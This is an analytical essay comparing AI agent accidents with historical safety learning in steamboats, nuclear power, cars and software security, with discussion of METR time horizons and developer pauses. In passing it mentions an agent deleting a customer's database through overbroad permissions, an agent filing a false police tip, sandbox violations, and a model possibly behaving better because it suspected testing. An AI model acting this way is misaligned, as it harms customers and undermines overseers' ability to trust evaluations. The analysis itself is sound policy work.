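In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in about 20 minutes, so the incident did little harm. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other plants, but it never did.

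On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody directly, but the cleanup took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

By December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant, and it collects reports of small failures so that every plant can learn of them. A presidential commission on the accident had urged the industry to police itself in this way.

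Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, a phrase people in the industry used about themselves. Another bad accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor, and regulators could shut down plants that were not at fault in response. Under a 1975 change to federal law, each company could also owe up to $5 million per reactor if an accident at another company's plant caused more damage than ordinary insurance covered.

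A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Federal regulators also wrote many new rules after the accident, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to the institute.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also relied on federal regulators to give its criticism force. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and only after that did INPO's criticism help force out the company's top executives. The lessons of earlier accidents also didn't last at every plant. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid.

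Three Mile Island partly supports the optimists, because the nuclear industry changed after an accident that killed nobody. But that accident cost $1 billion and frightened the country, while the industry had learned almost nothing from the much smaller failure at Davis-Besse. Trout has warned that an "AI Three Mile Island" could hurt the reputation of every AI developer. Developers who took that seriously would have a reason to inspect one another before such an accident happened.

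### Cars

By the time Congress passed a car safety law in September 1966, crashes had killed about 1.5 million Americans. The first general federal standards for new cars took effect in 1968.

Driving had become much safer before the new standards. In Langlois and colleagues' figures, deaths per mile fell by about two thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957, as roads, cars and drivers improved. The rate then fell by only 8% in the ten years to 1967, and by 39% in the next ten. The new standards helped, but so did the lower national speed limit Congress imposed in 1974. As with steamboats, ordinary learning reduced the risk per mile while the number of deaths stayed high, reaching about 51,000 in 1966.

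Car travel in the mid-1940s was roughly as deadly per mile as steamboat explosions had been just before Congress acted in 1852, although the car figures count vehicle miles and the steamboat figures count person miles. Steamboat explosions killed dozens of people at once, sometimes in front of a crowd, while car crashes killed one or two at a time, and no single crash was shocking enough to change the law.

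Carmakers also bore little of the cost of crashes, since drivers and their insurers paid for most of them. As late as 1966, a federal appeals court ruled that General Motors had no duty to design a car that protected people in a collision. Another court rejected that reasoning in 1968. In 1956, Ford had promoted seat belts and padded dashboards as safety features. Chevrolet outsold it and Ford soon dropped the campaign, though it isn't clear that promoting safety had hurt Ford's sales.

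Kroll and colleagues note that the car industry preferred to treat each crash as an isolated mistake by a driver. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers could build cars that protected people when drivers made mistakes. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologize at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Congress passed the federal auto safety law six months later. More than a million people had died in crashes before the book and the scandal gave the public someone to blame and led to the law.

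Agent accidents look a lot like car crashes. They are scattered, most are small, and companies can often point to a user's mistake, such as leaving a password in a file.

### What the successes had in common, and what agents have

Losses alone made steamboats and cars safer per mile, and AI companies' losses will probably make their products safer too. But boats, factories and cars kept killing large numbers of people until someone outside the business could inspect the product and reject it. Federal inspectors had that power over steamboats, and regulators have it over airliners and reactors. British boiler insurers and UL could only withhold a policy or a label, which worked less well on owners who didn't want one. AI agents mostly lack even these weaker checks. METR's staff at Anthropic can't stop a release, and a company can sell a coding agent without anyone's approval.

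For early accidents to build safety practice, someone also had to see many of them and have a reason to prevent more. Fire insurers saw losses across whole cities and paid for them. Agent developers can see failures across all their customers, but their contracts leave most of the cost with the customer, so they have less reason to prevent those failures.

In aviation and nuclear power, investigators found the causes of accidents and told everyone who might repeat them. The steamboat experiments and the warning about Davis-Besse show that a discovery helps little if only a few people know about it. The best reports on agent accidents, such as AISI's on its own test, are as open as any from the early days of aviation or nuclear power. But no agency is responsible for investigating agent accidents, and a company that wants to keep one secret usually can.

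Most of the big reforms followed a disaster, with electricity the clearest exception. No agent has yet caused anything like Brockton or Three Mile Island. The break-in at Hugging Face came closest in its effects, because it brought federal investigators to the leading developers, though it killed no one. The record of the other technologies gives only a little support to the hope that shocks of this size will be enough to bring reform, since Three Mile Island is the only case here in which an accident without deaths changed a whole industry.

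Inspectors also had time to learn what to look for, because the basic design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s. A boiler that passed its test in the spring had changed little by fall, whereas an AI agent can get a new model overnight. Frequent inspection, which British insurers used to deal with wear, would therefore work better than approving an agent once.

Agents have an advantage over boilers and cars because three companies supply most of the models. A group that small could agree on common rules and inspect one another, as the nuclear operators did. But most nuclear operators had local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes and lend one another their best engineers without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and could lose some by doing this.

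## What decades of insecure software show

Pessimists about AI agents argue by analogy with other software that costly failures need not lead to safety, since security flaws have cost companies money for almost 40 years and breaches continue. In 1988 a graduate student released a program, now called the Morris worm, that copied itself across the early internet and slowed or stopped thousands of computers. It got into some of them through a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write more data into a piece of memory than fits there. Attackers were still exploiting related mistakes in 2025.

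The comparison with software deserves more weight in one respect than those with boilers or airliners, because similar companies sell software and AI agents to similar customers, under contracts that leave most losses with the buyer.

### Why sellers neglect security

In 2001 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He compared how banks handled fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

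People also spend little to protect strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that someone might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop others from using that computer to attack Amazon. Users of AI agents similarly have little reason to pay to protect the websites their agents might damage.

Software also stays insecure because buyers can't judge security. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which half the used cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars refuse to sell, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. A company that makes its AI agent more careful has the same trouble charging extra for it.

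Whether independent testing is a good remedy depends on who hires the tester. The US government used to evaluate security products that it planned to rely on. Under later schemes, the seller chose and paid the evaluator, and so had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the newer rules and found none of them satisfactory. Sellers of AI agents could also look for lenient certifiers, unless the certificates come from insurers that also cover the agent.

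Finally, the first product to reach the market often wins. Software becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and switching is hard, so a flawed product can beat a more secure one that arrives later. Anderson considered it perfectly rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3." Sellers also attract programmers by making their products easy to build on, and security checks make that harder. For this reason, most Windows programs of the time ran with dangerously broad powers. Railway's easiest setup path, which gave PocketOS a token that could delete everything, looks like a recent example.

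### What the figures measure

It is harder than it seems to show that security has failed to improve, because the best-known figures mostly measure other things.

Reported cybercrime losses in the United States rose 26% to almost $20.9 billion in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* attributed more than $17.7 billion of this to fraud, and fake cryptocurrency investments were the largest source. In many of these cases, criminals deceived a person and the software worked as intended.

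Counts of known flaws are misleading too. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, the number published each year rose from about 14,300 in 2020 to 47,800 in 2025. In November 2026 alone, 17,223 were published, more than four times the monthly average for 2025. But a flaw enters the count when somebody finds and lists it, so the count also rises when people look harder. Many of the flaws listed in 2026 had probably been in the code for years. The latest surge began around April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws by itself. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) predicted 65,632 flaws for the whole year and warned that the number could be lower if a campaign to add missing records ran out. The total had passed 106,000 by the end of November.

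A better measure of danger is the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The annual count has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years, while the number of published flaws has more than doubled. The counts include only detected attacks, but they don't suggest that software is getting much worse.

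The clearest decline is in how well organizations apply available fixes. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes a yearly study of breaches. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organizations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%, and that the median time to finish a fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. Its data end in October 2025, so the surge in AI bug-finding can't explain the decline.

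Most of the work remains undone, even though the fix exists and the customer would bear much of the damage. This counts against the view that losses make customers careful. Companies are even slower to fix permissions. Among organizations' outside suppliers, Verizon found that fixing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions took close to eight months. An overly broad permission let an agent delete PocketOS's data.

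Programmers repeat old mistakes as well. More than 8,000 of the flaws published in 2025 were of a single type, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. The Stack notes that people have known about it for decades and can easily avoid it.

### Microsoft and the worms

Microsoft provides the best evidence that costly failures can change a software company. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers running Microsoft's web server in less than 14 hours. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Gartner, a technology research firm, advised companies hit by both worms to look for a different web server.

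In January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft employees that they should put fixing security ahead of adding features when they had to choose. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for flaws. The company put the cost at about $100 million. It later required security reviews during product development, and in 2004 it turned on a firewall by default in Windows XP. By Microsoft's own count, Windows Server 2003 needed 24 serious security bulletins over a period in which its predecessor had needed 62.

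So losses that fell mainly on customers eventually led the company that could prevent them to act. The worms were very public, nobody doubted whose product had failed, and large customers were talking about leaving. Few AI agent accidents have met any of those conditions.

Even so, the change came too late for some customers. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had fixed six months earlier. The worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and disabled a safety display for almost five hours. This caused no harm because the reactor was already shut down due to the hole in its lid. But nobody had planned for the possibility that a flaw in ordinary office software could affect a nuclear plant's safety equipment.

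Microsoft also did not keep applying the lesson. In 2023, hackers linked to China read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. A US government review board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had drifted from the priorities in Gates's memo.

Two attacks in 2017 test more directly whether one failure prevents a worse one. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March. In May, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. This was a clear warning, but six weeks later an attack called NotPetya used the same flaw, along with stolen passwords, to cripple shipping, drug and food companies. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts its cost at roughly $10 billion. Many companies had installed the fix by then,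 but NotPetya could enter a network through a single vulnerable machine and use the stolen passwords to spread to machines that had the fix.

### Removing a whole type of flaw

Anderson suggested in 2001 that if most security flaws were of the same type, a new compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) might remove a large share of them at once. Google has since done something similar with Android, its phone software.

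Memory-safety flaws, such as buffer overflows, are common in C and C++, older programming languages that rely on the programmer to use memory correctly. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that would misuse memory. As Google wrote more of Android's new code in Rust and other safer languages, the yearly number of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's flaws for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Google found about 1,000 times as many of them per line in its C and C++ code as in its Rust code.

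These are Google's figures about its own product, but the fall is too large to dismiss. Google also had to withdraw changes written in Rust only a quarter as often, and reviewers spent 25% less time on them. Companies will adopt a precaution much sooner if it also speeds up their work. For agents, that favors automatic undo over approval steps.

The improvement took a long time. The first stable version of Rust came out in 2015, 27 years after the Morris worm. Memory-safety flaws still accounted for about 35% of the zero-days Google counted across all products in 2025.

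Browsers and phones have become harder to attack too. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser makers' defenses are working, though they add that attackers may have become better at hiding. Attackers who escaped a browser's sandbox in 2025 went through the operating system or the hardware, not through a weakness in the sandbox. Some phone attacks now need three or more flaws in sequence, which partly explains why the number of phone zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025.

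Meanwhile, attackers turned to business products, which had a record 43 of the 90 zero-days in 2025. About half of the 43 were in security and networking equipment, where makers often failed to check the input their devices received, a basic and fixable error.

The successes were in browsers and phone systems, where a few large companies control the main products and can send a fix to nearly every user.

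### Two decades of cyber liability and insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who also worked on the study of lawyers and breach investigations, think the history of cyber insurance shows how little liability would do for AI safety. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. People who learned of a theft could sue, and by 2015 the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Companies bought insurance against those costs.

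Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, describe a 2012 meeting at which the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would make their customers safer. They expected insurers to find out which precautions were effective and give discounts for them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

That mostly didn't happen. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used two-step logins but not that it had forgotten to turn them on for old accounts. They set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often couldn't tell which precautions had been in place when an attack succeeded, partly because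 lawyers didn't want investigators to write that down. Insurers didn't foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums when it came.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should act early to require AI companies to test their systems and report harm, instead of waiting for insurers. Congress did not pass a general law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, two decades after California passed its law on stolen data.

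Their history is convincing about insurers but less so about liability. The companies that paid were mostly those that had lost people's data. The makers of the flawed software rarely owed anything, because their contracts excluded liability. Cybersecurity therefore shows what happens when the law puts pressure on firms in PocketOS's position, but making the supplier pay has hardly been tested. Anderson's banks are a closer precedent for supplier liability, since they ran the machines and could fix them, and liability seems to have worked in their case.

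Cyber insurance also covers too little of the damage to give insurers much reason to prevent it. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses, and that even an insured business recovers only 28% of its loss from the average breach.

Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring certain precautions, including two-step logins. He also argues that even a crude premium, based only on how widely a company deploys its product, discourages excessive growth because the company pays more as it deploys more. This is fair, but such premiums don't reward the more careful of two companies of the same size. Trout and colleagues themselves think that insurers could have blunted the ransomware surge by agreeing on minimum precautions earlier.

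### Making manufacturers responsible

In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable for careless security, but Congress didn't act on it. The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold there. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident affecting a product's security. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

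The more important duties begin on December 11, 2027, when manufacturers will have to design products securely, ship them with safe default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. These rules address Anderson's first two causes because they put a cost on the party that can fix the flaw and spare buyers from judging security themselves.

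The act won't do much about agent accidents directly. An agent that deletes its customer's data by mistake doesn't clearly count as an exploited flaw or a security incident, and services that run entirely in the cloud mostly fall under other laws. A rule on safe defaults could still help if it led toolmakers to issue passwords that give limited access unless a customer asked for more. It is far too early to know whether the reporting duty has made anyone safer.

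### The autumn of 2026

AI then gave attackers a sudden advantage, which tested how much defenders had learned. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks after September, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers used familiar methods but worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

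That judgment supports both sides. Decades of failures had taught the industry methods that still worked against a new kind of attacker, as optimists would predict. But the attacks did harm because many organizations had not applied those methods. If agent accidents follow the same course, the industry will know how to prevent most of them long before most companies take the necessary precautions.

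The defenders of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, did better. On October 21 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

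This was a near miss on a huge scale, and people handled it well. Researchers searched for flaws and found these two before criminals had done much damage with them. That discovery prompted the repair, rather than losses from the flaws. Agent developers could likewise search their logs for reckless steps that happened to end well, without waiting for a customer to lose something.

### Attackers and accidents

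The biggest weakness of the analogy is that security has opponents. Anderson imagined a program with a million flaws, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's flaw. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't follow from his own figures, but his point survives the correction.)

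Accidents differ from breaches in that no attacker is searching for the remaining flaws. Suppose an agent has 100 bad habits, and ten of them cause 90% of its accidents. A developer that corrects those ten prevents 90% of the accidents, but an attacker would use one of the other 90 habits. Ordinary losses should therefore reduce accidents more than they have reduced breaches. The rare habits would remain, though, and one of them could cause the worst accident.

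Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidents should in theory be easier to predict than attacks, but they expect AI to change too fast for past data to help much. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a stuck valve, a reckless agent can also look for a way around a barrier, which makes it a little like an attacker.

Agent accidents also tend to hurt the paying customer directly, while the victims of a data breach are often people whose information the customer held. Sellers should therefore face more pressure to prevent agent accidents. But ransomware also hurts the paying customer directly, and it was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 44% the year before. Direct harm to customers has not been enough to stop it, although ransomware gangs, unlike accidents, adapt to defenses.

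An AI developer can send a repaired model to nearly all its customers, much as browser and phone makers send updates, without each customer taking 43 days to install a fix. But it can't correct the passwords and permissions on its customers' systems. Thousands of separate companies manage those, and most are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers are already using.

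## Whether learning keeps pace with the growth of agent autonomy

Slow repairs do more harm when agents change quickly. A company that takes eight months to narrow its agents' permissions may have switched to a stronger model and given the agents longer jobs before it finishes. So the value of a small failure depends partly on how fast companies give agents more work, and how fast the lesson reaches everyone who could repeat the mistake.

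### How long a task agents can do

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of agents' growing ability. METR hires skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. (Opus 4.6 is the model that deleted PocketOS's database.) Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR had few tasks that long, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements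 above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment.

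Trout and colleagues use a four-month doubling time for agents' time horizons, which is faster than METR's older estimate of seven months and amounts to eightfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier update, put recent growth higher, at about tenfold a year, but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed, the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

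However, a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always require the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

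Horizons may also greatly overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside those companies. Naam estimates that the trend implies a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Naam extrapolates the 26.7 hours from a different index, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If he is right, there is more time to learn than a four-month doubling suggests.

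### How long agents run alone

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works without supervision. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task in benchmark tests.

Most runs in practice were much shorter. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. But the longest runs were growing quickly. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. This increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so users were probably getting used to leaving the agent alone. Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval in over 40%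 of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

### How long a lesson takes

If the horizon doubles every four months and a lesson takes two months to learn, tasks are about 1.4 times as long by the time it is learned. They are 8 times as long if the lesson takes a year, and 512 times as long if it takes three years. The table shows the same calculation for some actual delays, using both four-month and seven-month doubling times.

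| Delay | Length | Growth in tasks, 4-month doubling | Growth in tasks, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway extends its undo window after the PocketOS deletion | 1 week | 1.04× | 1.02× |
| A typical organization finishes fixing a software flaw that attackers are using | 43 days | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Anthropic discovers its agent's false police tip | 2 months | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| A lesson waits for the next revision of AIUC-1, the agent safety standard | Up to 3 months | 1.7× | 1.3× |
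| METR replaces a set of tasks that had become too short | 6 months | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| Organizations' suppliers fix half of their weak passwords and permissions | 8 months | 4× | 2.2× |
| Insurance claims start to affect prices | 1 year or more | 8× | 3.3× |
| California goes from its first bill on advanced AI to a law in force | 23 months | 54× | 10× |
| The EU's new product liability rules go from proposal to application | 50 months | 5,800× | 140× |

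Fixes are fastest when one company can change its own product. They take longer when other people have to act, and legal responses take longest. The recorded delays in discovering failures are probably shorter than the true delays, because they leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet.

The larger multiples shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody knows whether the trend will continue that far. A horizon 5,800 times as long as 12 hours would be about 35 years of one person's work. The growth rate makes little difference to a repair that takes a few weeks, but legislators can't predict what agents will be doing when their law takes effect. Rules about particular tasks are likely to be out of date by then, though a duty to report accidents could still be useful.

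### Safeguards that last and safeguards that wear out

Some lessons remain useful as agents take on longer tasks. A company that learned in 2025 to give its agents passwords with limited access would still benefit several models later, unless an agent found a way around them.

Other safeguards get weaker as agents work longer without supervision. Railway's 48-hour undo window only helps if someone notices the deletion within two days. An agent that deletes a volume on Monday and keeps working until Friday could leave its user with nothing to restore. Human review also gets harder. If a programmer needs 5 minutes to review an hour of an agent's work, an eight-hour task needs 40 minutes, and the programmer will be tempted to skim it.

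Longer jobs also give an agent more chances to do damage. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a destructive mistake in each hour's worth of work. The risk is 0.01% for a one-hour job and about 0.08% for an eight-hour job. If jobs became eight times as long over a year, developers would have to cut the hourly risk by seven eighths in that time to keep the risk per job constant.

Developers may be able to reduce recklessness as fast as agents' tasks grow. Sandbox violations fell 92% between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, in roughly the time it takes for the length of tasks agents can complete to double. If the models behave as well in real work, recklessness fell much faster than tasks grew, but it is hard to know whether they do because the newer model suspected it was being tested.

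Wider use speeds up learning, too, because faults appear sooner, but developers then have to fix them faster to keep the damage down. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million jobs. A developer whose agents do 100,000 jobs a day will wait an average of 100 days to see it. If use grows 4.5-fold, the average wait falls to 22 days. But during a 60-day repair, the agents will do 27 million jobs instead of 6 million, and the fault will cause an average of 2.7 further accidents instead of 0.6.

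### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues made the best real-world attempt to compare these trends, using public data for 2023 to 2025. They wanted a measure of incidents relative to use, like road deaths per mile. They set each data series to 1 in its first year, normally 2023, then averaged the incident series into one index and the use series into another.

The incident index combines four series:

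- reports in the AI Incident Database about generative AI
- OpenAI's figures on complaints, moderation and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- 173 lawsuits involving generative AI

The usage index combines counts of Gemini users, ChatGPT users, and daily ChatGPT messages with the amount of text and other data that models process and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures.

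By 2025, incidents had grown 3.8-fold and use 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues then recalculated this ratio leaving out one data series at a time, and it still fell by 69% to 89%. When they left out every possible pair of series, the ratio fell in all but one case. In that case, the incident index contained only the companies' own disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

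These checks show that no single series drives the result, but they can't detect a bias that most of the series share. Companies prefer to hide failures, and the press may lose interest in AI mistakes as they become familiar. Both would make AI look safer than it is. The moderation figures have the opposite bias, because a company that looks harder for abuse finds more of it. The usage index has problems too. For example, Google runs AI on every search, which inflates the amount of data that models process.

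The only comparison within one company is much less encouraging than the main result. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the moderation figures per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may explain part of the difference.

Much of what the index counts, such as copyright lawsuits and accounts banned for misuse, has nothing to do with reckless agents. The index also gives a wrong refund policy the same weight as a death.

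### Slowing down

In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he leads, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) The delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic more time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

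Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. The delay is therefore evidence that a developer can slow down without a disaster happening first, but not that small failures make developers slow down. The summer's accidents may still have influenced what standard Anthropic considered acceptable.

He called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is plausible, since other developers kept going and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. If task length doubles every four months, a six-week pause by the whole industry would avoid about 27% growth, while a delay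 of two to three days would avoid less than 2%.

The estimate may miss some of the benefit, because Anthropic can use the six weeks to make its own model safer even if the pause barely delays dangerous capabilities. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But pausing training doesn't affect agents already in use, so customers can keep giving them longer jobs and wider access during the pause.

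An evaluator could finish about one round of tests during the 14-day wait, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a new model's time horizon. That is long enough to catch some problems, but not failures that take two months to discover.

Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China, and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and prefers legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a "speed limit" on AI improving itself among Amodei's proposals. Lifland's estimate of many years is for aligning superintelligent AI, whereas companies could, if they decided to, do within months much of what would prevent another PocketOS deletion.

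### Using AI to find and fix faults

AI can also speed up the repairs. In an August 2025 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them, averaging about 45 minutes per task. In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

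However, writing the fix is often the shortest part of the delay. Suppose a company takes 60 days to notice a fault and 7 days to write a fix, and its customers take 43 days to install it. If the length of agents' tasks doubles every four months, tasks become almost 1.9 times as long during those 110 days. If AI writes the fix in an hour, the process still takes 103 days. If AI also monitors the agents and notices the fault within a day, the process takes 44 days and tasks become only 1.3 times as long. AI would therefore help most by reading agents' logs, which contain far more than people could check.

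A monitor has to know what to look for, and AI is weaker at working that out. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The newest models came close. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. For now, AI probably speeds up the search for familiar mistakes more than the recognition of new ones.

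The same tools speed up AI development. A METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If AI cut the time needed to learn a lesson from two months to one, but also cut the doubling time for task length from four months to two, tasks would still be 1.4 times as long by the time the lesson was learned.

### Whether unreliable agents slow their own spread

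None of this matters much if companies refuse to give unreliable agents dangerous work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to refuse, and there is some evidence that agents are still unreliable enough for them to do so. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

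Early use of agents was also fairly cautious. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, programming made up about half of what agents did through its models, and only 0.8% of their actions looked irreversible. At that rate, though, agents taking 100 million actions a day would still take 800,000 irreversible ones.

But a company can profit from an agent that often fails. Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $27 per task in the benchmark tests that O'Shei describes. If an agent at that price succeeded only half the time at a job that a person would do for $500, each success would cost about $54, plus the cost of checking. The company would still want to use it as long as it could spot the failures and they did no harm, or harmed only outsiders. Companies' spending on access to models grew about 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, even though many business leaders said they feared errors.

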